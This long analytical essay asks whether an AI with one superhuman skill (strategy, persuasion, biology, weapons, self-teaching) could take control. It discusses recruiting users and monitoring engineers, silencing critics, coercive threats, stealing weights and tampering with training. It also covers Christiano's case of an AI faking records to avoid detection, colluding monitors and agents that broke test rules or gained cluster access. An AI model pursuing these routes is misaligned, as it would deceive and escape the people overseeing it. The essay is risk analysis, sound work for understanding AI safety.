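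Long relationships could help an AI recruit people. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might have revealed whether they were lonely, resentful or sympathetic before it asked for anything, and it could begin with favours too small to report. Karnofsky says he is very worried about AI companions because they would be well placed to gain human allies, though he dismisses the idea that an AI could "mind-hack" strangers.

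AI companions have weaknesses as recruiters, though. The company that runs one can scan its conversations, so it could discover the recruitment even if no user reported it. The AI also can't choose who confides in it, and an engineer who maintains an AI company's monitoring would be more useful to it than thousands of devoted users with no access to anything important. To gain power through its users' devotion, the AI would have to know which people it needed and what to ask them to do.

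### Agents that outplay the best human groups

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* therefore proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen have the relevant skills, which include predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading them, delegating work, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan.

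The essay argues that AI agents won't pose existential risks before they reach human level at strategic action, but probably will soon afterwards. If someone created a strategically superhuman agent whose goals were incompatible with human interests and whose abilities nobody could limit, the author would consider humanity defeated from that day. People might live on for years, but largely under the agent's control. The author especially fears attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs demand strategic skill.

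This threshold suits the question of which comes first, since an agent could cross it while being very bad at nursing or plumbing. But it is a demanding test of a single skill. According to the essay, strategic action covers a broad range of skills, and an AI that had them all could probably replace many managers, diplomats and lawyers. Of the abilities discussed so far, this one could accomplish the most steps of a takeover, largely because it is the least narrow.

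One of the two main objections from commenters on the essay was that people will have AI advisers too. If a general's adviser suggests whatever a hostile agent would think of, the agent has to beat the general and the adviser together, and it might never do so. The author accepted that the standard agents have to beat would keep rising and that people might stay ahead of them, but expected agents to be able to use most of the same aids. Brain implants and genetically enhanced children would be exceptions.

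This reply shows how an agent might match a well-advised government, but that is not enough for it to win, because the government would still start with control of the army, the courts and the power stations. However, the objection assumes that the government's advisers are loyal. If they were copies of the agent the government was trying to restrain, better advice might not help.

The other commenter observed that skill achieves little without resources. An agent on a laptop with hardly any money could be a brilliant strategist and threaten nobody. The author answered that the definition already covers this, because it refers to what an agent can do in its actual situation, so the laptop agent would not qualify. The commenter still doubted that even the most capable human groups are very powerful without large resources, but agreed that a superhuman strategist with $10 billion could do a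 fair amount of damage.

Defining superhuman political skill to include resources makes it more plausible that an AI with that skill could defeat humanity, but makes the claim less useful as a warning. An agent that can already outmanoeuvre the best human groups in the real world has much of the power it would need, and how it got that power still has to be explained. Evaluators would want to detect the skill before the agent had the money and allies to use it.

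That is hard to do, because it may take a year or more to find out whether a strategy works, as with the business that Fable 5.2 planned for Mollick. Developers also cannot let an AI practise on real governments thousands of times. The attack on Hugging Face did not even improve the agents' test scores, which suggests that their technical skill was far ahead of their judgement.

### Whether long plans favour the machine

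Even a gifted strategist might gain little from planning far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI's edge over people would be largest in short, well-defined tasks and shrink in long-term planning. They reasoned that fairly simple rules capture the predictable part of long-term events about as well as complicated ones do, and that the rest is too chaotic for anyone to forecast.

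Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect AI analyst could explain 90 per cent of the variation in next week's events and a competent person 60 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the variation ten years ahead were predictable, and simple rules could explain 18 per cent, the AI's advantage would fall from 30 percentage points to 2. People who used AI for short tasks could then compete with an AI that made long-term plans. Barak and Edelman also noted that chief executives tend to be only moderately more intelligent than average, which suggests that leadership depends heavily on qualities other than intelligence.

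Paul Christiano agreed that AI would probably do best at short, well-scoped decisions, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could delay the danger significantly, though not indefinitely. He rejected the inference from chief executives' test scores, replying that chief executives are quite intelligent and also draw on experience and on abilities that intelligence tests measure poorly. He added that companies choose them imperfectly, so their scores are weak evidence of how much ability matters.

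Christiano's more important reply was that a dangerous AI might not need to be an exceptional planner. A company might train an AI to write software and reward it according to how well the software seems to work in its first hour. The AI might then learn to fake the records. If the company discovered this weeks later and trained the AI not to do it, the AI might learn to stop, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody would ever catch. An AI that learned never to be caught would have a reason to care about the distant future, and it could pursue that aim with superhuman short-term skills and only human-level planning. Christiano guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

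He also doubted that people could rely on short-term AI tools for protection. If AI were superhuman at short tasks, people would need AI to monitor other AI, and the monitors might share the faults of the AI they were monitoring and side with it.

A small advantage in judgement can also add up over many decisions. An agent with a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent, equal bets will finish ahead about 89 per cent of the time. On a single large bet, its chance of winning is only two percentage points better than even. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger against a coup, which depends on a few irreversible decisions, than against the slow accumulation of money, contacts and trust. However, slow accumulation gives other people time to react and developers time to make AI cheaper and better at ordinary jobs.

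### Defeating only the people who object

Kokotajlo describes a short route past the point of no return that avoids most of these difficulties. In it, an AI merely reassures people in power that its safety method worked. The AI only has to neutralise the people who would restrain it, because its position would then improve with time. In 2020 he described these opponents as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts.

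The experiments make this more plausible than mass conversion. People are easiest to move to action when they already agree, and executives selling a product have a strong reason to believe it is safe. The assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues failed because it had too few opportunities to persuade people. The AI would not have that problem, because it would be arguing with a few people who had asked for its opinion.

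Kokotajlo adds that rivalry between AI systems might not protect people. Several systems with different aims could all benefit from silencing the same critics, much as European empires conquered other peoples while fighting one another. But a system could also benefit from exposing a rival, and Karnofsky hopes that responsible companies will use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. The outcome would depend on whether the systems expected to gain more from having people's trust or from removing people.

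By 2026 the opposition was also larger than Kokotajlo described. It included AISI and, at times, the companies themselves, as OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI would find it hard to talk people out of such a response when the evidence was in thousands of recorded events. It would have to avoid leaving that evidence for as long as people could still change their minds.

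It is also hard to attribute this route to a superhuman skill. The route is easy because people take most of the steps themselves. If a company would have dismissed its critics anyway, the AI's arguments made no difference, and a mediocre persuader would have done as well as a brilliant one. The case for an early point of no return is then quite strong, but it depends more on human carelessness than on the AI's abilities.

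An AI that silenced its critics would still not be in control. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, the AI convinces a government that certain restrictions will keep the AI safe, and then needs time to overcome them. Until it did, people could still switch it off, and a scandal or a new government might give them a reason to. Persuasion could plausibly lead to a point of no return while people still did most jobs, but for lasting control the AI would have to keep its advantage during the years companies spent learning to replace those workers.

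## Biology, weapons and the difference between destroying and ruling

An AI that was outstanding at designing weapons and poor at most other things could do enormous harm without persuading anyone. Transformer compares such a system to a toddler with a gun, who can kill without understanding much. The comparison also suggests the limits of this kind of power, since the toddler would not be able to run the household afterwards and would still depend on others for food.

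Destroying takes less ability than ruling because a society depends on many things. Suppose a country relies on ten essential services, and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting control of each. The attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of wrecking at least one service but only a 0.1 per cent chance of running all ten. A destroyer can also stop once the damage is done, whereas a ruler has to keep the services working for years among people who want them back. An AI could therefore gain a major strategic advantage, in Sotala's sense, with far less ability than it would need to govern.

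### From a design to a working protein

Biology is the usual example of a dangerous speciality, and AI is improving at it quickly. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Its partner Onava made 322 small proteins and tested whether they attached to their intended targets, as many medicines must. Of these, 35 (10.9 per cent) did, according to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

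That rate is useful to a laboratory. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 26 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. But success varied widely between the five targets, with 18 of the 35 successes for one target and only one for another. Someone without a laboratory would have a list of designs and no way to tell which ones bind.

Binding is also only an early step. A protein that binds may still fall apart, attach to the wrong targets as well, have no useful effect or be unsafe, so it needs further tests. OpenAI used specialised tools to choose which designs to make, and its models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

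Each later test takes equipment, materials and time. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), AI's major gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on this laboratory work. A better designer may reduce the number of failed experiments, but somebody still has to run the others. Even so, some researchers already use AI to design new viruses, and Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that this research is outpacing regulation.

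### Novices with an expert adviser

An AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work, and those it recruited might know little biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether advice could make up for this. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

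Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI helped more with the easier stages. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

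The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

How the participants worked helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without access became more confident.

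The trial probably overstates what novices could do by themselves, because it supplied the building, equipment and materials. But its models are now old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a model released to selected organisations in June 2026 beat every earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge. Higher scores alone would not overturn the trial's result, since its models already outperformed experts on similar tests, but better models may also be better at teaching novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

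The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. An AI would gain far more from one biologist than from a dozen willing novices. The harm it could do with its biological skill would then depend on its skill with people.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesised that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, and then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The table combines Vermeer's account with the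 passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A cataclysm, but no plausible way for AI to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction not ruled out, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
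| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat if someone secretly made enough of certain very potent greenhouse gases, though AI's part in this is unclear |

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. RAND adds that an attacker might combine several methods and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

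RAND judged that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four requirements. It would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, keep working without people to maintain it, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The last three are broad abilities, and the AI would also need expertise in biology or weapons. The study is therefore evidence that one skill would not be enough to cause extinction, although one skill might be enough to kill millions.

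Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have to be close to self-sufficient to complete an attack on humanity. Vermeer argues that it would still have to continue the attack after society had begun to collapse. RAND expects that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard for an AI to cause and could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. But he does not call it impossible, and he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

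The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any list drawn up by people less capable than the AI they are imagining. But it is hard to assess a method that nobody can describe, and commenters on the reply wanted at least one concrete alternative.

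The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On this view, an AI would take control first and could then kill people by any means and over any length of time, so RAND's arithmetic about survivors would no longer matter.

The example shows that control can require very few deaths, but not that destructive skill is enough to gain it. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, but Britain had no German army on its soil and did not surrender. An AI that could only destroy would be closer to the bombers over Britain.

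### A weapon that disarms its opponents

AI research might instead produce a weapon that disarmed every rival by disabling their nuclear forces or making their missiles useless. The weapon's owner could then threaten them without fear of retaliation. This would be the most direct way to turn skill at technology research into power, and some defence analysts worry that such "wonder weapons" could arrive suddenly.

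James Fearon and Alex Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubt that it will happen. Fearon, a political scientist, wrote a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and Weisiger wrote *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Both ask what a state could do with AGI, so most of their doubts apply at least as strongly to an AI with a single skill.

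To overcome a nuclear-armed state, Fearon argues, an attacker needs either a first strike that destroys all of its nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has 200 such targets and the attacker destroys each with 99 per cent reliability. The chance that none survives is

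0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.95 per cent against every target, and the defender could respond with decoys. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons need not arrive by missile.

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which happens once, against an opponent that has hidden its forces. Engineers usually come to trust a complicated system by watching it work, and they would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred tries. An AI might improve simulations of the strike, but Fearon points out that people would find it very hard to tell whether its forecasts were any better.

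More intelligence also cannot give an AI information it has no way to obtain. If a general chooses a direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. Weisiger similarly argues that opponents in strategic contests learn to be unpredictable. Against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, even a perfect player wins only a third of the games. He cites the German conquest of France in 1940 as a brilliant plan that could have ended with the attacking army cut off and encircled. A better strategist might have found the plan with the best odds, but it could still have failed.

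Uncertainty about whether a weapon will work deters only an attacker with something to lose. By Shulman's rule, an AI that expected its makers to replace it soon might accept odds that no government would. Such uncertainty may therefore not prevent an attack, though it still makes it unlikely that the attack would give the AI control.

Even a weapon that works has to be built in quantity. Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for a swarm of drones. Before the swarm could win a battle, people would have to build factories, make thousands of small design decisions and train an army to use it, while different parts of the organisation pursued their own interests. An AI that was superhuman only at research would need people to do all this, and they would then have the weapon. The AI would gain power only if the drones secretly obeyed it, or if the people who commanded them did.

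Opponents would adapt in the meantime. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would be limited by how fast it could replace its losses. He also expects a military AI to have blind spots, as current systems do. These would be especially dangerous for an AI with a narrow advantage, since a determined enemy would look for its weaknesses and keep attacking them.

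These objections are weaker if the defenders have no time to react. Fearon accepts that an AI could greatly help an attacker in the short run if it could disable the enemy's communications while protecting its own side's. Like Karnofsky, both scholars put much trust in disconnecting critical computers from outside networks. But Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached machines that had no internet connection. The effects of such sabotage are usually temporary, though, so an attacker would have to follow it with an invasion or a change of government.

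Fearon admits he has no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, an ability he considers fanciful. He also takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims. His argument is strong when the attacker is an outsider with a new weapon, but it does not cover an AI that the defenders already trust with their own forces.

False beliefs about wonder weapons could be dangerous even if the weapons never work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. An AI that encouraged this fear might start a war, but it could not choose who held power afterwards.

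### Threats and the people who keep the power on

Winning battles does not guarantee obedience. Weisiger observes that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would let a country get its way in everyday disputes. Threats might get round this problem, because people who are frightened enough may govern themselves as the attacker wishes.

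Fearon takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that nuclear weapons changed politics because their owner can hurt a population without first defeating its army. A very destructive AI might likewise make demands without conquering anyone. For the threat to work, refusing has to look worse than obeying. In a simple model, people give in if

(r − o) × H > C,

where H is the harm threatened, C is the cost of obeying, r is the chance that the harm follows a refusal and o is the chance that it happens even if they obey. Suppose that H is 100, C is 20 and r is 50 per cent. If people trust the AI to keep its word, o is zero, the left side is 50 and they give in. If they think there is a 40 per cent chance that it will attack them anyway, the left side falls to 10 and they refuse.

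A threat therefore needs a believable promise as well as a believable weapon. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that demands permanent control, because once people had given up control, they could not make the AI keep its promise. They might also regard permanent submission as nearly as bad as the attack, which would make C very large.

The AI's dependence on people weakens the threat further, because an attack that killed the engineers and electricity workers who keep the AI running would also destroy it. A government that knew this would assume that r was small and might refuse the AI's demands. An AI that planned to survive would have to threaten less harm, or threaten only people whose work it could do without.

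Nuclear powers also make threats that would ruin them if carried out, and other governments still take these threats seriously. Fearon compares a crisis between such powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI could bid in the same way even if it were not certain to carry out an attack. But people would have strong reason to accept a high risk themselves if giving in meant permanently losing control of their future.

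Nuclear weapons have been much better at protecting their owners than at making others obey. North Korea is poor and has few weapons compared with the United States, yet its arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous. The American arsenal has not persuaded North Korea to give up its own. An AI might therefore do best to demand only that people leave it switched on. If agreeing meant a loss of 2 on the scale used above, a 5 per cent chance that the AI would carry out its threat would be enough to make them agree.

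But North Korea has territory and an army, while the AI would run on computers in buildings other people own. Its threat would reveal that it was hostile, and governments could publicly agree to its terms while they searched for its copies and prepared defences against its weapon. Such a truce would help the AI only if it gained more from the time than governments did, and an AI with one outstanding skill would still have much to learn.

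## Whether an AI could teach itself the skills it lacks

Bostrom thought that an AI could use some outstanding skills to acquire others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI very good at AI research that builds its own social skills. According to a blog's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), he described every other intellectual ability as within the "indirect reach" of a system that can learn.

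Even if an AI could eventually teach itself the skills it lacked, to take over it would have to learn them before people discovered it, before a rival caught up, and before AI in general could cheaply do most human jobs. So it matters how long each missing skill would take to learn, and whether the AI could practise it without anyone noticing.

### What an AI needs in order to learn

Suppose an AI is a superb hacker but needs to learn how to recruit accomplices. It needs experience, either from records of other people's attempts or from its own, and some signal of which attempts worked. It also needs computing power to turn that experience into better behaviour, and a way to retain the improvement from one attempt to the next.

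The AI could use hacking to steal private messages that show how swindlers win people's trust, and to steal the computing power to study those messages. But to learn how people react to its own approaches, it would have to approach someone and wait, perhaps for months, because a recruit who agrees at once may be talking to the police. Skill at AI research would give the AI a better method of learning, but it would still need this experience to learn from.

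### Learning without changing the model

Training stores what a language model knows in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that companies freeze the weights when they release a model. The model can still learn from what it reads during a task, such as the manual for an unfamiliar program. Learning this way is quick and may take only a few examples, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends.

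A model also cannot keep every session in its working memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older open model. The model uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is reading, while its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token it read in training, about 35 million times less. A million tokens would therefore fill 320 gigabytes of working memory. Newer designs compress working memory, but an AI that spent months learning a job would still have to discard most of the detail.

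Agents work around the problem by writing notes, saving procedures and building software tools for later sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well this works in 120 professional tasks, each a chain of five assignments. In one task, an engineer first lists the faults fixed in newer versions of a processor design, then uses that list in later assignments to test the team's own chips, repair them and warn customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the chains, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

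Strict marking accounts for some of this. An assignment has 27 requirements on average, and an agent that misses one fails. If it met each requirement 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 58 per cent of assignments. Opus 5's pass rate also didn't fall steadily along the chain. It was 86 per cent on first assignments and between 66 and 85 per cent on the later ones it reached. The test doesn't show how much the notes helped, because it has no comparison with agents that started each task without their earlier notes.

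*Learning on the Job* (2026) compares an agent with and without memory. With no memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts. Notes from its own experience raised this to 10.3 per cent, and instruction raised it to 17.0. With notes built up by another model, Sonnet, it reached 28.9 per cent. An agent can therefore gain more from a better agent's experience than from its own, although Mistral Large still failed in most attempts.

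Patel doubts that an AI can learn a real skill from notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each beginner try once and then leave written advice for the next. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is more optimistic, predicting that better notes and longer working memories will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The answer probably depends on the skill. A note can record which server has a weak password, but it would help much less in judging whether a nervous recruit was about to confess.

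### Changing the model itself

Further training can build a skill into the weights, but it may also damage what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by mixing old material with the new, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, the extra weights work well for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

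*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model as it learned tool use, then finance, then biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A method that used the model's previous version as a teacher finished at or above the starting score in all three subjects, but methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced them best, though unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

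*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) also found, on a single task, that updating a model's weights caused less forgetting than learning within a session and prepared the model better for later situations. The system stored each experience and trained on it repeatedly, because an agent in the real world meets each situation only once.

Researchers disagree about how close a general solution to continual learning is. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying one in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, replied that the new proposals still relied on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating the weights may be closer than most people assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's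 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, noted in January 2026 that agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

An AI with a perfect method for teaching itself new skills would still need access to its weights, which the company that made it controls. To retrain itself, it would have to steal a copy of them and find hardware to train it on, or tamper with the company's own training runs. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026 had at least reached suitable hardware.

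An AI might find it easier to train a separate, smaller model as a specialist than to change its own weights. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one powerful chip to train small models for particular tests. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent before this training and 51.1 per cent for the versions that companies had trained. But agents sometimes beat the companies' versions on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version, which Google had also trained to do many other things, scored 67 per cent.

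Such specialists can be cheap to train. In one run, an agent took the same Gemma model from 0 to 37 per cent on a set of programming exercises in a little over nine hours. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost up to about $30 more. The agents did much worse at creative writing, where their models scored about 10 per cent at best, while the companies' versions averaged 70. Some agents broke the test's rules by downloading a model that somebody else had already trained, but this would be a sensible shortcut for an AI that simply needed the skill.

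Agents are getting better at training models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), two models studied records of stronger models training other models. Their scores on the same test rose by 9 and 17 points, and the better one reached 30 per cent. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that agents also do better when people turn their own experience of training models into reusable procedures. However, *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a finding by Lim and colleagues that agents repair their code and run the training again but rarely reconsider their first plan. That is a serious fault in an AI teaching itself something unfamiliar, since its first idea of what to practise may well be wrong.

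### Whether practice in one field helps in another

An AI wouldn't have to practise politics if it could learn political skill by practising mathematics. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that a model that has practised millions of checkable tasks will become a general problem-solver that can handle a business or an election it has never seen.

Some experiments support the idea that training in one field can improve a model's skills in others. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9, although the problems contained almost no programming. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that practice at games improved results in algebra by 21.8 per cent. The training method also seems to matter. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites a finding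 by Huan and colleagues that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped in many other fields, while training a model to imitate worked solutions helped much less.

Other results suggest that training an AI in one field can make it worse in others. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly harmed performance in other fields, and the gap between mathematics and those fields grew as training went on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped every other field the paper covered, while training on writing database queries appeared to make mathematics worse. Its figures are statistical bounds rather than test scores, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of the size of the effects.

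Transfer looks weakest when an agent has to act in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments included a shopping site, a household simulator and a crafting game. On average, the models improved by 51 and 41 points in the environment they trained in, and by about 3 points in the others. One model's score on the shopping site fell from 29 per cent to 10 per cent after it trained in a simple grid world.

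More varied practice may help. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 tasks in artificial apps, such as making a playlist in a music-streaming service. This raised its scores on two other tests of agents by 7.8 and 9.8 points, with no loss in mathematics or science. Xi and colleagues also found that models trained in several environments, one after another, forgot little. So an AI could perhaps add skills one at a time if it had somewhere to practise each one.

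Most of these experiments used small models, and large ones may transfer more of what they learn to other tasks. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from training in coding and reasoning, which is a striking example of transfer. But hacking is very close to programming, and nobody has shown that practice at coding produces skills much further from it, such as recruiting an accomplice or holding a coalition together.

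How well an AI learns conversation depends on the signal of success it is trained on. The model that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics improved from 4.3 to 29.9 on a test of open-ended conversation. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better. A third was trained on chat, using a separate model that predicted which replies people would prefer. It reached 61.2 and almost matched the first in mathematics. A stand-in for human judgement can therefore teach social skills that checkable answers don't. Researchers have already used one to make AI more persuasive, but it can only predict the kinds of reaction that people have already supplied, such as which of two replies they prefer. There is no comparable dataset showing which officials will keep a dangerous secret for a year.

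### How long the practice would take

A skill can be slow to practise even when success is easy to check. Patel's example is using ordinary software and websites, where AI had improved more slowly than in coding. Anyone can see whether an agent bought the right item on Amazon, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, so developers have to build copies of such sites.

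A simple formula shows how much this matters:

learning time = (attempts needed ÷ attempts at once) × length of one attempt.

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how widely the time can vary.

| Kind of practice | Attempts needed | Attempts at once | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute exercises | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 minutes |
| Attempts that take 30 days | 100,000 | 100 | 82 years |
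| The same, with far more attempts at once | 100,000 | 10,000 | 300 days |
| The same, with a thousand times the sample efficiency | 100 | 100 | 30 days |
| The same, but in 20 successive rounds | 100 | 5 | 20 months |

Faster computers would barely shorten the 82 years, because almost all of that time is spent waiting for the world to respond. Running more attempts at once would help, but an AI could hardly hide 10,000 month-long attempts to recruit people. Sample efficiency, meaning how few attempts a learner needs, makes the greatest difference. There may be a lot of room to improve it, since Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans.

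The 30-day figure is still too optimistic. If an AI makes all 100 attempts at the same time, it can't use what it learns from one attempt to improve another. People usually learn such skills by trying, failing and trying something different. With 20 rounds of five attempts, the AI would need 20 months, however fast it could think between rounds.

Practice also costs money and attracts attention. At $1,000 an attempt, 100 attempts would cost $100,000 and 100,000 attempts would cost $100 million. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the AI would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 of them unnoticed. Over 100,000 attempts, it would almost certainly be noticed even if the chance per attempt were only one in 10,000.

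An AI could learn to attack a new kind of software very quickly, since it can run its own copy of the software and see at once whether the attack worked. Short conversations are also fairly easy to practise if the AI already talks to millions of people. Laboratory biology is slower, because cells take days to grow and someone has to tend them. The hardest skills to practise are those such as keeping accomplices loyal, running an organisation or seizing a government, where the results come late, each failure does serious damage and people are likely to notice.

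### Ways around the wait

The need to learn new skills probably won't hold AI back for long. In 2021, language models could not reliably do arithmetic, and five years later they were solving famous open problems. Anyone who assumed in 2021 that they would keep lacking the same skills would have been badly wrong. Someone who forecasts that AI will improve only at what it already does well needs to give a specific reason why it won't learn each of the skills it lacks.

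Simulation might replace much of the real experience an AI would need to learn a skill. Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games by playing dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for just as long. He suggests that future models might build simulations of their own work and practise in them, though he calls this speculative. An AI that did this could rehearse a negotiation thousands of times overnight against simulated officials.

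Rehearsing in simulation would be useful only to the extent that the simulated officials behaved like real ones. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. An Atari game, by contrast, has fixed rules and shows the score. If the simulated officials were slightly too trusting, the AI would become very good at deceiving them and would discover the error only when a real official raised the alarm. Simulation could greatly reduce the number of real attempts the AI needed, but it would still need some.

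Copying is a stronger advantage. A hospital has to train every surgeon separately, while an AI company can load one improved set of weights onto every machine it runs. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and build what it learned into the weights that all its copies share. Users would then willingly supply practice and feedback through their ordinary work, so an AI secretly learning how offices make decisions, or whom managers trust, would not need to run suspicious experiments.

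Nothing on that scale exists yet. Patel points out that the successful systems that learn from use each learn one thing from an enormous number of people. One, which predicts the edits programmers will accept, handles more than 400 million requests a day. An AI trained with current methods can't learn much from a single company's habits, because one company doesn't produce enough examples. An AI that needed to understand one ministry or one general would have the same difficulty.

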